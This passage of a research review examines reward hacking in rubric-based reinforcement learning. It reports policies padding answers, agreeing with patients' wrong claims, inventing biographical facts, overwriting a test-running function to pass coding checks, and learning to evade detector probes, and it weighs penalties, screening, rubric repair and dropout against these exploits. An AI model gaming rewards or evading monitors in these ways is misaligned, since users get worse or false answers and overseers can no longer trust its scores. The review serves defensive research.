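Ryu and colleagues reproduced the pattern on the same data with a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Satisfaction of presence-based items rose by 15.0 points and satisfaction of absence-based items fell by 3.2. The average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer only 3.1% of the time. In one example, the trained policy is asked whether allergies cause coughing. It answers, writes "Stay well!", and then answers again several times at greater length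 until the text breaks off. In a vector calculus example, the policy correctly calculates the work done as 2π. It then adds a "verification" that calls the force field conservative, which would make the work zero, but keeps 2π as its answer. A rubric that asks only for the correct value and its derivation would give this answer full marks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies the omissions without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changes. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no item forbade it, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the last two edits are no larger than noise.

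### How far to trust the judges without a rubric

Instructions still influence judges that have no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges to include conciseness and relevance among the five aspects they assessed, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but some of the judges' preference for the untrained model comes from these instructions.

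Ryu and colleagues show how much the wording can matter. They tested several trained models with these instructions and again with a set from a different paper. One model, trained with extra criteria written in advance for each question, beat the untrained model 20.7% of the time under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They left the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward out of the second test because it did so poorly in the first, so it isn't known whether the reversal would hold under the second set.

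*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found the reversal in medicine, using its own instructions, a different policy (Qwen3-4B) and two judges from different companies. Both judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 65.7% and 93.6% of decided pairs. During training, the policy's score on the detailed HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that training never used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

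Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. In science, one of the two judges preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of decided pairs, while the other preferred it in 1.2%. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. A shortage of penalties probably does the most harm where a long answer can hide an important decision or a dangerous error.

### Correlation and cause

Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Their closest evidence is a set of correlations over eight checkpoints of the medical run. They subtracted each question's average so that hard questions, which have both lower scores and more errors, wouldn't distort the result. After this adjustment, satisfaction of presence-based items correlated with answer length at 0.53 and with the number of incorrect claims at 0.20. Satisfaction of absence-based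 items did not correlate with length.

This adjustment removes differences between questions but not the shared drift over training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The correlation with the *share* of claims that were incorrect was also close to zero (−0.01). The answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, and there is little sign that the policy became less accurate per claim as it satisfied more rubric items.

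HealthBench's more balanced rubrics can't explain why conciseness, rated without a rubric, fell by 1.38 on HealthBench and 2.91 on RubricHub. The policy never trained on HealthBench rubrics, and these ratings don't use them. The team describes the smaller declines on HealthBench as consistent with the balance of its rubrics, which put 76.1% of the weight on presence-based items and 22.5% on absence-based ones. A likelier reason is that the questions differ, since answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench and 2.8 times longer on RubricHub.

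Some of the decline also came from judge error. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one, without changing the rubrics, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, a reduction of about four fifths in science. Each configuration had only one training run, so part of these differences could be chance. The team leaves direct tests, such as adding penalties, to future work.

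### Can a rubric list every fault?

The team offers a reason why rubrics mostly check for things an answer should contain. A writer can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting that a good answer needs, but it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, off-topic, overconfident or subtly false. If this is right, a team that adds penalties one at a time will never cover every fault, because the list has no end.

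The argument is strongest for specific faults, because nobody writing the runner's rubric would think to forbid the claim that stretching rebuilds cartilage. But a rubric can cover such faults with general items, which are easy to write. "Contains no repetition or filler" covers the second and third answers to the allergy question as well as any other padding, and "Every factual claim is correct" covers the cartilage claim. The second item is harder to judge than to write, because the judge has to know the subject well enough to notice the error.

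Padding is a better test, because a program can measure length exactly. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built on clinicians' conversations with AI models, applies one general rule. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, the adjusted score is

s − c(ℓ − 2000),

where s is the rubric score, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is 0.0000294. The report uses a larger c of 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of questions. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a group of cooperating models that answer clinical questions, shows developers responding to the rule. They added a length target to the models' instructions, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. They didn't aim lower because answers under 2,000 characters had scored worst in their data, having dropped content that the rubrics wanted.

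A general rule like this deters padding only if its penalty is large enough. In the medical run under the strong judge, answers grew by 3,692 characters while the rubric score rose by 13.5 points out of 100. With the smaller c, the rule would deduct 10.9 points for that growth, so the score would still rise by 2.6 points. With the larger c, it would deduct 28.9 points, and the score would fall by 15.4. These constants were not designed for RubricHub, so the calculation only illustrates how the size of the penalty can decide whether padding raises the score.

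An ordinary yes-or-no item against padding is also at a disadvantage. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 26 items each, so one more item of average weight would be worth 3.7 points. If the extra text earns 13.5 points, the policy can fail the new item and still gain. Once an answer has failed the item, further padding loses no more points, whereas a deduction per character keeps growing. Presence-based items, meanwhile, reward each addition. This may be why two general items, on necessity and factual correctness, shortened answers only from 9,195 to 8,457 characters when Ryu and colleagues added them to every rubric.

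One rubric item can describe a whole class of faults, so the enumeration argument is wrong about wording. It is partly right about incentives, because the item needs a weight or scale that grows with the amount of fault in the answer.

Length may also be only part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length during medical training, which made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The paper attributes the problem more to compensation between criteria than to any missing item. But lowering the maximum length isn't the same as penalizing padding, because it doesn't reward the policy for choosing well what to leave out.

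## Experiments on what penalties suppress and what they cause

A team can test what a penalty does by training one policy with it and one without it, keeping everything else the same. A team at Scale AI ran this comparison on rubrics and found that removing the penalties changed nothing. Another team ran it on a coding task without rubrics and found that penalties can eliminate an exploit if the detector is accurate enough.

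### Rubrics with and without pitfall items

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, the Scale AI team had a language model write a rubric for each training question, usually giving it a reference answer. Each item is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, meaning a common mistake or omission. The medical and science datasets have about one pitfall per question, which is 13.1% of the items in medicine and 14.5% in science.

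In training, the team gave pitfalls a weight of 0.9 instead of the writing model's small negative weights. The reward is a weighted sum in which an essential item counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The team says its training pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. At these weights, pitfalls make up about 16% of the reward in the medical dataset.

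For the ablation, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items | 37.2% |
| No pitfall items | 37.2% |
| No category labels | 38.8% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

The team suggests that a language model may be bad at writing pitfalls because writing a useful one requires anticipating how the policy will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise. A vague or irrelevant pitfall penalises nothing the policy does.

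The published examples suggest another reason. The instructions for medical rubrics require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Under GRPO, deducting a point for leaving something out has the same effect as awarding a point for including it, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. "Does not mention" pitfalls therefore work like ordinary content items. For example, in the rubric for a question about treating acid build-up in the blood, one pitfall deducts a point if the answer does not mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. Another item already awards 4 points for explaining that doctors correct it only partly at first to avoid that risk, so removing the pitfall would hardly change what the policy learns.

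Some pitfalls may also have rewarded the faults they were meant to penalize. The medical pitfall is true of a bad answer, so it needs a negative weight. A science pitfall in the same release begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume" and names a solubility rule. It is true of a good answer, so it needs a positive weight, but its printed weight is −1. If the team trained on both items as worded and gave them the same sign, one of them would have rewarded the fault. However, the team may have reworded the items first, and a judge that sees the label "Pitfall" may interpret them as intended.

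The test was also poorly suited to detecting a useful penalty. HealthBench rubrics put most of their weight on content that an answer should include, and the team did not count exploits before or after. The scores have no error bars. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy trained on rubrics written by the same model, also with reference answers, scored 35.9% on the same 1,000 questions, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The ablation is fair evidence that penalties a model writes in advance do little for the overall score, but it doesn't test patching, in which the writer has already seen the exploit.

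### Penalising and screening in a coding task

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. A program ran each solution against tests and gave it 3.0 points if it passed them all, plus 0.5 if the code compiled. The environment had a loophole that let a solution redefine the function that ran the tests and so pass without solving the problem. Unlike in rubric training, the researchers could tell exactly which solutions had used the loophole.

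Researchers compared two responses to a rollout that a detector flags as cheating. A penalty lowers the rollout's reward, normally by the 3.0 points that a correct solution earns. Screening drops the rollout from the training update, so it neither reinforces nor discourages the behavior.

The team published its first results in December 2025, with three runs per setting. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. The team then simulated worse detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Penalties still suppressed cheating better than screening, but they reduced coding ability more. Across all detectors and accuracy levels, cheating ended above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3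 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

Penalties do harm when the detector flags a good solution by mistake. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so the penalty discourages everything in that solution, whereas screening it out only wastes it. But screening can also fail. In one run, the detector removed more than half of the rollouts, and the few cheating answers it missed then dominated the update.

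### How accurate the detector has to be

The 3.0-point penalty allows the break-even calculation from the theory section to be checked against real runs. Let a be the detector's accuracy on both cheating and honest answers, and s the share of problems that the policy solves honestly. Cheating earns 3.5 − 3a on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a), where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honesty pays better when

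a > 1 − s/2.

| Problems solved honestly | Detector accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 35% | 82.5% |
| 49% | 75.5% |

Wong and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. For a detector with 90% accuracy and a policy that solves about 35% of problems, they calculate an expected reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

A policy that solves few problems is harder to deter from cheating. In the first round, one of the three runs with a 90% penalty ended with a high rate of cheating, which raised the average for that setting to 15%. The team traced this to problems that the policy usually got wrong. On those problems, an honest wrong answer earned 0.5 while cheating earned an expected 0.8, so GRPO reinforced cheating even though the detector caught 90% of cases. A penalty of 4.0 would have reduced the expected reward for cheating to −0.1, but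 it would also have punished each false alarm more heavily.

The second round tested the size of the penalty with ten runs per setting. Penalties of half the normal weight, or with a detector that rarely fired, did not reduce cheating. Across the configurations, the larger the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward early in training, the fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). But developers can't simply raise the weight until the exploit disappears, because very heavy penalties can make the policy worse at the task. When the team doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that the policy solved less than half as many problems as before training.

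The choice of detector mattered as much as the weight. Wong and colleagues used language model judges with a general description of reward hacking, and probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. They trained the main probes on examples from other tasks. With either type of detector, most runs still ended in cheating, and the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the judges and probes. A policy can't learn a pattern from random mistakes, so they are less harmful than systematic ones. A probe trained on cheating answers from the same task suppressed the exploit in every run that reused its original random seeds. On new seeds it still kept cheating down, but the policy learned to evade it about as much as it evaded the probes trained on other tasks.

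### From code to open-ended answers

Wong and colleagues also built two environments that look more like rubric training. In a medical chat task, a judge gave 1.0 to an answer that agreed with a physician's reply and 0.5 to a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Half the questions ended with a misleading suggestion, such as "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums and protect against cavities?" The policy learned to agree with the patient. In a biography task, the reward was the sum of scores for detail, factual correctness and quality. The policy learned to invent facts because doing so raised the detail score more than it lowered the correctness score.

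The plain probe penalty had no effect in either task. The plain judge penalty helped somewhat in the medical task and not at all in the biography task. The team then lowered the detection threshold, mixed in easier questions and used a more capable judge. These changes cut the rate of agreeing with patients who were wrong by 23.2 points, with no loss of medical accuracy, and the rate of hacking in biographies by 86.2 points. Ablations showed that the threshold and the better judge mattered most for the biographies. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a penalty can suppress unsupported assertions, an exploit that hand-written rubric items have tended not to reduce. The probe remained weak, catching 68% of inventions in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the policy trained.

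Three things limit how far these results apply to rubrics. Hacking the coding task earns the full reward at once, while padding or a keyword list usually gains only a few of many points. The detector in these experiments was separate from the reward that the policy exploited, whereas a penalty item usually relies on the same judge that the policy has already exploited. And all the runs used one small model.

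The arithmetic carries over better than the rates do. If an exploit wins every point in a rubric and the penalty equals the rubric's total weight, the same condition applies, with s as the honest score. For a policy that honestly earns a quarter of the points, the judge would need to be 87.5% accurate on the penalty item. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the weaker judge was less accurate than this on ordinary verdicts and the stronger one was more accurate. Most published penalties are much smaller than the rubric's total weight, so deterring an exploit that wins every point would take an even more accurate judge.

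### Rephrasing and switching to another exploit

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, as Wong and colleagues found in their coding runs. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test set before the coding runs, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector solved 19.4% of problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The fixed test set would have given a team little help in choosing a judge for a penalty item.

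Less evidence exists on displacement, in which a policy gives up a penalised exploit for one that no rubric item covers. Showing it directly would require penalising one exploit and counting the others with and without the penalty. None of the studies below did this, but two changed a reward to close one gap and measured a new one.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied rewards computed by programs that check constraints such as word counts. A policy trained this way meets more constraints but answers the request less well. The team first added a second reward for text to which the original model assigns high probability as an answer to the request alone. The policy then produced repeated phrases, which score well because they are very predictable. The team fixed this by capping the new reward, so that text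 more predictable than a normal answer earns nothing. Their setting has no rubric or penalty item, so it is only an analogy for how fixing one exploit can create another.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, editing a clinical answer to recommend a needless high-risk test did not lower its score under the ordinary weighted sum. The same edit lowered the score by 1.4 points when the criteria were grouped word for word, and by 5.8 points when each group was rewritten with a failure clause. So the clause penalized a fault that no criterion had mentioned. But naming a relevant item without analysing it earned 2.2 points under the rewritten version, although grouping alone had removed any gain from doing so (−0.3). The 2.2-point gain is only about twice what a harmless paraphrase produces, and it may come from the rewriting and not from the clause.

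A penalty can also remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault. In Wong and colleagues' medical task, the policy began to use phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, although the reward depended only on the diagnosis. The policy could avoid a penalty on opening praise by dropping only these phrases, and still agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis.

### Short and evasive answers

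An answer that contains very little breaks few prohibitions. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of when an empty answer would score higher than a policy's usual answers. Before training, their medical policy satisfied 27.6% of the presence-based items and 51.6% of the absence-based ones. An empty answer satisfies no presence-based items and all absence-based ones. If x is the share of the rubric's weight on absence-based items, the untrained policy scores 0.276(1 − x) + 0.516x and the empty answer scores x. The empty answer scores higher once x passes 0.36. For the trained policy, which met more of the presence-based items, the threshold is 0.46.

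The actual share in those rubrics was 8.6%, so giving an empty answer was a bad strategy. But a team that adds a penalty after every inspection and never adds content items moves towards the threshold. The estimate assumes that the policy would break new prohibitions as often as the old ones. If the team adds only prohibitions that the policy is currently breaking, as patching is meant to do, it will reach the threshold sooner than estimated. An evasive answer such as "Please see a physiotherapist" would do better than an empty one, since it also breaks no prohibition and may earn the item for referring the runner to a professional.

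Yoon and colleagues found the same kind of answer when programs check the constraints. When a request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three strong judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the constraint. Across five models that the team trained on such constraints, the average share of constraints satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

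There is more evidence on direct length penalties, because several teams have switched them on or off, and they do control length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports an ablation in which a model's answers grew rapidly without the penalty while its reasoning stayed the same length. With the penalty, both grew at a similar pace. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses grew without limit and became unstable when the length penalty was removed and the evolving rubric was kept. When training rewarded only correct final answers, with neither rubric nor length penalty, responses shrank to almost nothing. Here the rubric kept responses from becoming too short, while the length penalty limited padding.

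The harm a length penalty does depends on what it shortens. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model whose score on CL-bench, a benchmark for learning from supplied material, rose from 22.8 to 24.6 after rubric training. The researchers then reran the training with a penalty on reasoning length that started at 8,000 tokens and grew until it cancelled the reward at 16,000. The score fell to 20.91, lower than before rubric training. The model's reasoning averaged 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty started, possibly because reasoning length varies a lot between answers and a low average is the safest way to keep the longest ones under the limit.

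Rubric training can shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training on the paper's own rubrics. The researchers measured length to look for reward hacking, and they warn that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts. Likewise, a drop in length does not prove that a penalty against padding has worked.

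### Lost caveats and summaries

A penalty for self-praise may also remove honest caveats, as Moonshot AI warns about Kimi K2. None of the ablations described here counted caveats or summaries, so the concern is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

Wong and colleagues' coding results make the reasoning more credible. Detector accuracy correlated with final coding performance in the first round, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening, so false alarms do harm skills that the detector was never meant to affect. Suppose the judge flags the caveat to the runner, "I can't examine your knee", as self-assessment in a third of the answers that contain it. A 4-point penalty then lowers the scores of those answers by an average of 1.3 points. Unless another rubric item rewards the caveat, the policy will drop it.

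A test would take little work. A team could collect a few hundred questions, half of which call for a caveat, and count the caveats in answers from a policy trained with the rubric item and one trained without it. If the item reduced caveats only on the questions that don't need one, that would be an improvement. If it reduced them on both halves, it would have removed a useful habit.

### Judges and negated criteria

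On a penalty item, "true" means a bad answer, and developers evidently expect judges to get this wrong, because their instructions explain it at length. The grading prompt in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) follows the HealthBench format and tells the judge to decide whether the criterion is met "and not whether the response is good or not". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains in more detail that the description of a negative item may also mention what a good answer should contain, and that the judge must ignore this and look only for the fault. Its prompt also states whether each item is negative.

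These warnings show that the developers consider the mistake likely, but not how often it happens. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a related error, in which a judge correctly explained what was wrong with an answer, then marked the criterion as met. The criterion may not have been a negative one, so the example shows only that a verdict can contradict its own explanation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists other cases, in which strong judges passed answers that broke a restriction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted a report that included material from outside the permitted years, 2019 to 2023. GPT-5.4 saw that an agent had merged some repetitive software tests, as the rubric required, but overlooked the ones the agent hadn't merged. A judge has to check the entire answer to confirm that a restriction holds, but needs only one good example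 to confirm that something is present.

The most careful measurements concern omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then tested whether judges with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy lower. Across eight judge designs, the judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't make the detection of omissions good enough to use.

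Fox and colleagues improved their judges by having them first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. In the break-even condition, p − f is therefore only 0.22 for the first and 0.31 for the second. A penalty of 4 points would, on average, lower the score of an answer with an omission by about 0.9 or 1.2 points more than that of a complete one.

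How well a judge can apply an omission penalty depends on its wording. "Omits important safety information" is the kind of open question that judges answer almost at random. "Does not mention swelling, locking or being unable to bear weight" names the facts to look for, like the checks that helped. Medical notes differ from answers to a runner, and the rubric writer has to know in advance which facts matter. But the result suggests that a penalty for a general omission will rarely deter anything, and that a penalty for a specific one might as well be a positive item, which is easier for the judge and has the same effect on GRPO.

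None of these studies compares a judge's accuracy on the same fault worded both ways. A team could test this without expert labels by giving the judge the same answers twice, once with "Praises itself instead of giving the content" and once with "Gives the content without praising itself". The two verdicts should always be opposite. Whenever they match, at least one is wrong, so the judge's average error rate on the two items is at least half the rate of matches. If that rate is high, better wording may not help much. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that rewriting unclear HealthBench criteria raised macro-F1 agreement with human markers only from 0.681 to 0.689, though the rewriting changed just 5 of the 34 criteria.

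## Experiments with remedies other than adding penalties

A penalty item helps only after someone has noticed the exploit, and its effect depends on how well the judge applies it. In 2026, four research teams tried other ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. One repaired the rubric before training, one left out random items, one changed how the verdicts combine, and one restricted what the judge sees. None of them compared its method with an evolving rubric, and only the team that changed how verdicts combine also tested an added item. The results therefore mostly show how much each remedy improves on a static rubric or a simpler reward, not whether it works better than patching the rubric.

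### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, object that evolving rubrics "adapt only to the behaviors that the policy has already produced during training". Their method, RubricArmor, looks for exploits in advance by having a language model imitate a policy that cheats. For each training question, it repeats five steps:

1. An attacker model reads the question and the rubric, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
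2. The judge grades the answer. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
5. The judge grades the same answer again. A reviewer model approves the change only if the answer now fails because of the defect and valid answers would still pass.

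The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted repair. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until a repair adds the missing check.

The team first tested the rubrics without training a policy. On nine sets of paired answers, they measured how often each rubric scored the better answer higher, with half credit for ties. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question reached 70.1%. The refinement method from *Chasing the Tail* raised this to 74.0%, and RubricArmor raised it to 77.1%.

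In one ablation, the attacker only described possible defects and wrote no answers. Accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair, and on one set of chat questions it was 5.6 points worse. The team suggests that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers. In another ablation, the attacker wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw, and accuracy was 72.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a concrete bad answer with a confirmed defect. Similarly, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, pitfall items that a model guessed in advance did not improve the score. The ablations also favour patching, which starts from a real answer.

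For the training test, the team generated rubrics for 2,000 user questions and used them to train three small Qwen models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the results on three general benchmarks, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and metric. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics had a slightly higher raw win rate on one benchmark (39.99% against 39.64%), but RubricArmor led after correcting for length (33.64% against 31.89%). On HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, the same model's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with unrepaired ones.

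The team calls these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not count exploits in the trained models' answers, and the published scores have no error bars. There is fairly good evidence that RubricArmor writes better rubrics, but only weak evidence that it prevents hacking.

The method probably misses some of the most common exploits. Its instructions require the attacker to submit an actual answer, not a plan or a message to the grader, which rules out most outlines and appeals to the judge. Padding will rarely count as a defect that seriously harms the task. The team instead handles self-praise in the judge's prompt, which tells the judge to go by what the answer does, not by its claims of compliance.

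An accepted repair can also be too weak, because acceptance only requires that the cheating answer lose some of its reward. All criteria have equal weight, so in a rubric of five, a cheating answer that now fails one criterion still scores 0.8. GRPO would still favour it over an honest answer that meets three criteria and scores 0.6.

Yang and colleagues are right that patching starts late, but a simulated attacker may miss tricks that the policy finds. They describe their method as a complement to evolving rubrics, though they haven't tested the combination. The combination should be easy to build, because the repair steps need only a bad answer and a description of its defect, and a rollout from training can supply the answer. A team that patches by hand could also use the fifth step alone to check, before resuming training, that a new rubric item lowers the score of the answer that prompted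 it.

### Leaving out random items

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a trick that satisfies one of its items earns reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's items from the reward at every step, always leaving at least three. All rollouts for a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, since GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

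The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. It regularly regraded answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The out-of-distribution test questions came from other benchmarks. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

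The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in.

| Test and policy size | Claude's score, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Gap between judges, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
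| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Dropout rarely hurt, and peak scores were about the same with and without it. After the peak, policies trained with dropout declined more slowly. Extending the 8B runs to two full passes through the data did not eliminate the difference.

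The team recommends dropping 30% to 50% of items, but the evidence for that range is weak. In the 8B medical runs, Claude's average score was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 with 20% dropout, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. Only the 4B medical setting has a repeated run. With 50% dropout, the policy scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, and the lower score is no better than the score without dropout. The difference between these identical runs is larger than every medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8B, of 6.4 and 7.0 points, are much harder to attribute to chance.

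Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens dropout. In a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an injury of small children, three items require the answer to say that it becomes rare after about age five. Dropping each item half the time removes all three on only one step in eight. The team's variant, Block Dropout, groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout outscored ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest difference comes from the repeated 4B medical setting, where ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs, 26.2 to 25.1.

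The researchers say only that the criteria He and colleagues added to every rubric take extra work to write. The one rival method they tested gives more weight to the items on which a group's answers differ most. The policy trained with it scored 27.0, which is 1.2 points lower than with no intervention. Shao and colleagues select items for their evolving rubric on a similar principle, so the result is a slight reason to doubt that approach. However, it comes from a single run, and the difference is well within the noise.

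Dropout leaves much of the hacking in place. The 8B science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In the 8B medical run, the share of items that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Dropout also can't penalise a fault that no item mentions, and it should do little against an exploit that earns credit on many items at once, such as self-praise with a lenient judge, because some of those items remain at every step.

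### A penalty that is missing on some steps

The RubricHub rubrics have no negative weights, so these experiments can't show how dropout affects penalties. The team's mathematics suggests that if dropout removes every item with the same probability d, each item's expected effect on the differences between answers shrinks by the same factor, 1 − d. A penalty that outweighed the gain from an exploit would then still outweigh it on average. But as the team notes, this describes the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

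That division can weaken a penalty when rubric items are randomly dropped. Suppose that half the answers in a group contain self-praise, that the answers are otherwise equal, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the penalty is larger than the most self-praise can gain. With the full rubric, a self-praising answer has an advantage of −1. If each item is instead dropped half the time, the advantage is still −1 whenever the penalty is present. When the penalty is missing and at least one exploited item remains, self-praise raises the score, and the division turns even a small gain into an advantage of +1.

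| Items the exploit wins | Average advantage, no dropout | Average advantage, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.03 |

In a real group, answers differ in other ways, which makes these swings smaller. The direction is still a concern, because dropout weakens the penalty most against exploits that win many items, which do the most damage. If the judge also misses some cases, the average can rise above zero. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because its weight has no effect on the steps where it is dropped.

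The simplest solution is to drop only content items and always keep the penalties. The paper lists criteria that are never dropped as a possible extension, but the team did not explore it. By the break-even condition, this would make the penalties more effective than they are without dropout. In the earlier example, where the judge caught only 60% of self-praise, the exploit gained 3 points and lost an average of 2.2 to a 4-point penalty. If the exploited item is present only half the time, the exploit gains 1.5 points on average, so the penalty deters it again.

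However, honest content would also earn half as much, and an empty answer would become more attractive. Without dropout, an empty answer outscores the untrained medical policy once absence-based items carry 36% of the rubric's weight. Dropping half of the content items and none of the others lowers that threshold to 22%.

### Combining verdicts differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps every item at every step but replaces the weighted sum, because a weighted sum lets easy items make up for a missed critical one. Its method, ProRubric, uses the grouped reward from the theory section, in which one failed criterion or failure clause voids its whole group.

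In the medical experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained for 300 steps on each version of the reward, with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained models on HealthBench's detailed rubrics (coverage) and on the physician-written criteria kept out of training (appropriateness).

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
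| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

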